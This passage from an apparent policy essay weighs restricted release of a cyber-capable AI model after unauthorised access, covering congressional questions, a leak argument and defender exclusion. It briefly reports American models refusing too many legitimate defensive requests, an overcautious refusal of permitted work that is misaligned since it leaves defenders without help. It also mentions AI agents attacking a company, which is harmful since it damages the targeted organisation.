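Members of Congress objected more to the process than to the idea of restricting a model. Duncan (2026) reported in the Washington Post that a bipartisan group of House members had asked whether other developers should expect the same treatment. The senators later asked who makes these decisions, how a company can appeal, and how officials distinguish an isolated jailbreak from an unacceptable risk. These questions matter to anyone who runs an early-access programme, because the government could cut off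 every partner on a mere suspicion that the wrong people have a model, and there is no published standard for restoring access.

### Whether leaks show that restricted release fails

After the Mythos incident, David Lindner of Contrast Security said that a leak "was bound to happen" because so many people had access. Critics could build a broader argument against restricted release from this. It would have three premises:

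1. A restricted release protects people only if everyone outside the chosen group is kept out.
2. A group large enough to be useful will eventually let somebody in.
3. The people who get in will include those the restriction was meant to stop.

If all three are true, the restriction keeps a valuable tool from honest users while dangerous ones get it anyway. The developer might as well release the model to everyone or share it with no one.

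The record supports the second premise fairly well, at least for large programmes that last for months. The third is less certain. The only confirmed outsiders apparently built websites, but a capable spy would be harder to detect, so the lack of a confirmed spy is weak evidence that none got in.

The first premise is the main weakness. Anthropic restricted Mythos to give defenders a head start, which can be useful even if a few outsiders get in. Bloomberg revealed the unauthorised access on 21 April, two weeks after the launch. By then, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, Mozilla had used a preview of the model to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in its Firefox browser. The leak did not undo those repairs. Nobody knows how many of the flaws attackers would have found, so the number alone does not show how much harm the programme prevented.

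A general release would also have given the model to many more attackers than a leak. If 1,000 people would use the model for attacks, releasing it to everyone nine weeks earlier would give them 9,000 person-weeks of use. A leak that gave five of them access for two weeks would give them ten person-weeks. Even if each of those five were 100 times as dangerous as the average attacker, their use would be equivalent to 1,000 person-weeks. These numbers are invented, but the comparison does not depend much on them, because anyone who can get into a restricted programme could also use a public model.

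There is an exception if the restricted version has fewer safeguards than the public one would. Anthropic later released Fable 5, a consumer version of Mythos 5, with strong limits on hacking tasks. An intruder who reaches a version without those limits gets something no general release would have offered. This is a good reason to guard such versions more strictly, and to give partners the safeguarded version if it is enough for their work.

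The strongest objection to restricted release is that it leaves out many defenders. About 50 organisations had Mythos, but attackers can also target hospitals, small companies and volunteers who maintain widely used software. Lindner worried that smaller firms would struggle to keep up with attacks that use AI. Limits on models can also hinder defence. The senators' August letter noted that the company that OpenAI's agents attacked in July had to use a Chinese model to investigate, because American models refused too many of its requests. Restricted release could therefore do more harm than good if wider release would have helped the excluded defenders more than it helped attackers.

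After a leak, some attackers may have a tool that most defenders lack. The developer should admit more defenders, especially those who maintain widely used software, while closing the route the intruders took. This is practical if only access has leaked, because the developer still controls the model. A leak of the weights ends the defenders' head start. If the weights of a model like Mythos had leaked after one week, as LLaMA's did, defenders would have had only that week before attackers could use it without supervision.

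A developer planning a restricted release should assume that its partners' head start over attackers could end early. It can ask partners to begin with the flaws that would do the most damage if attackers found them, and agree in advance which other defenders would get access if the model leaked.
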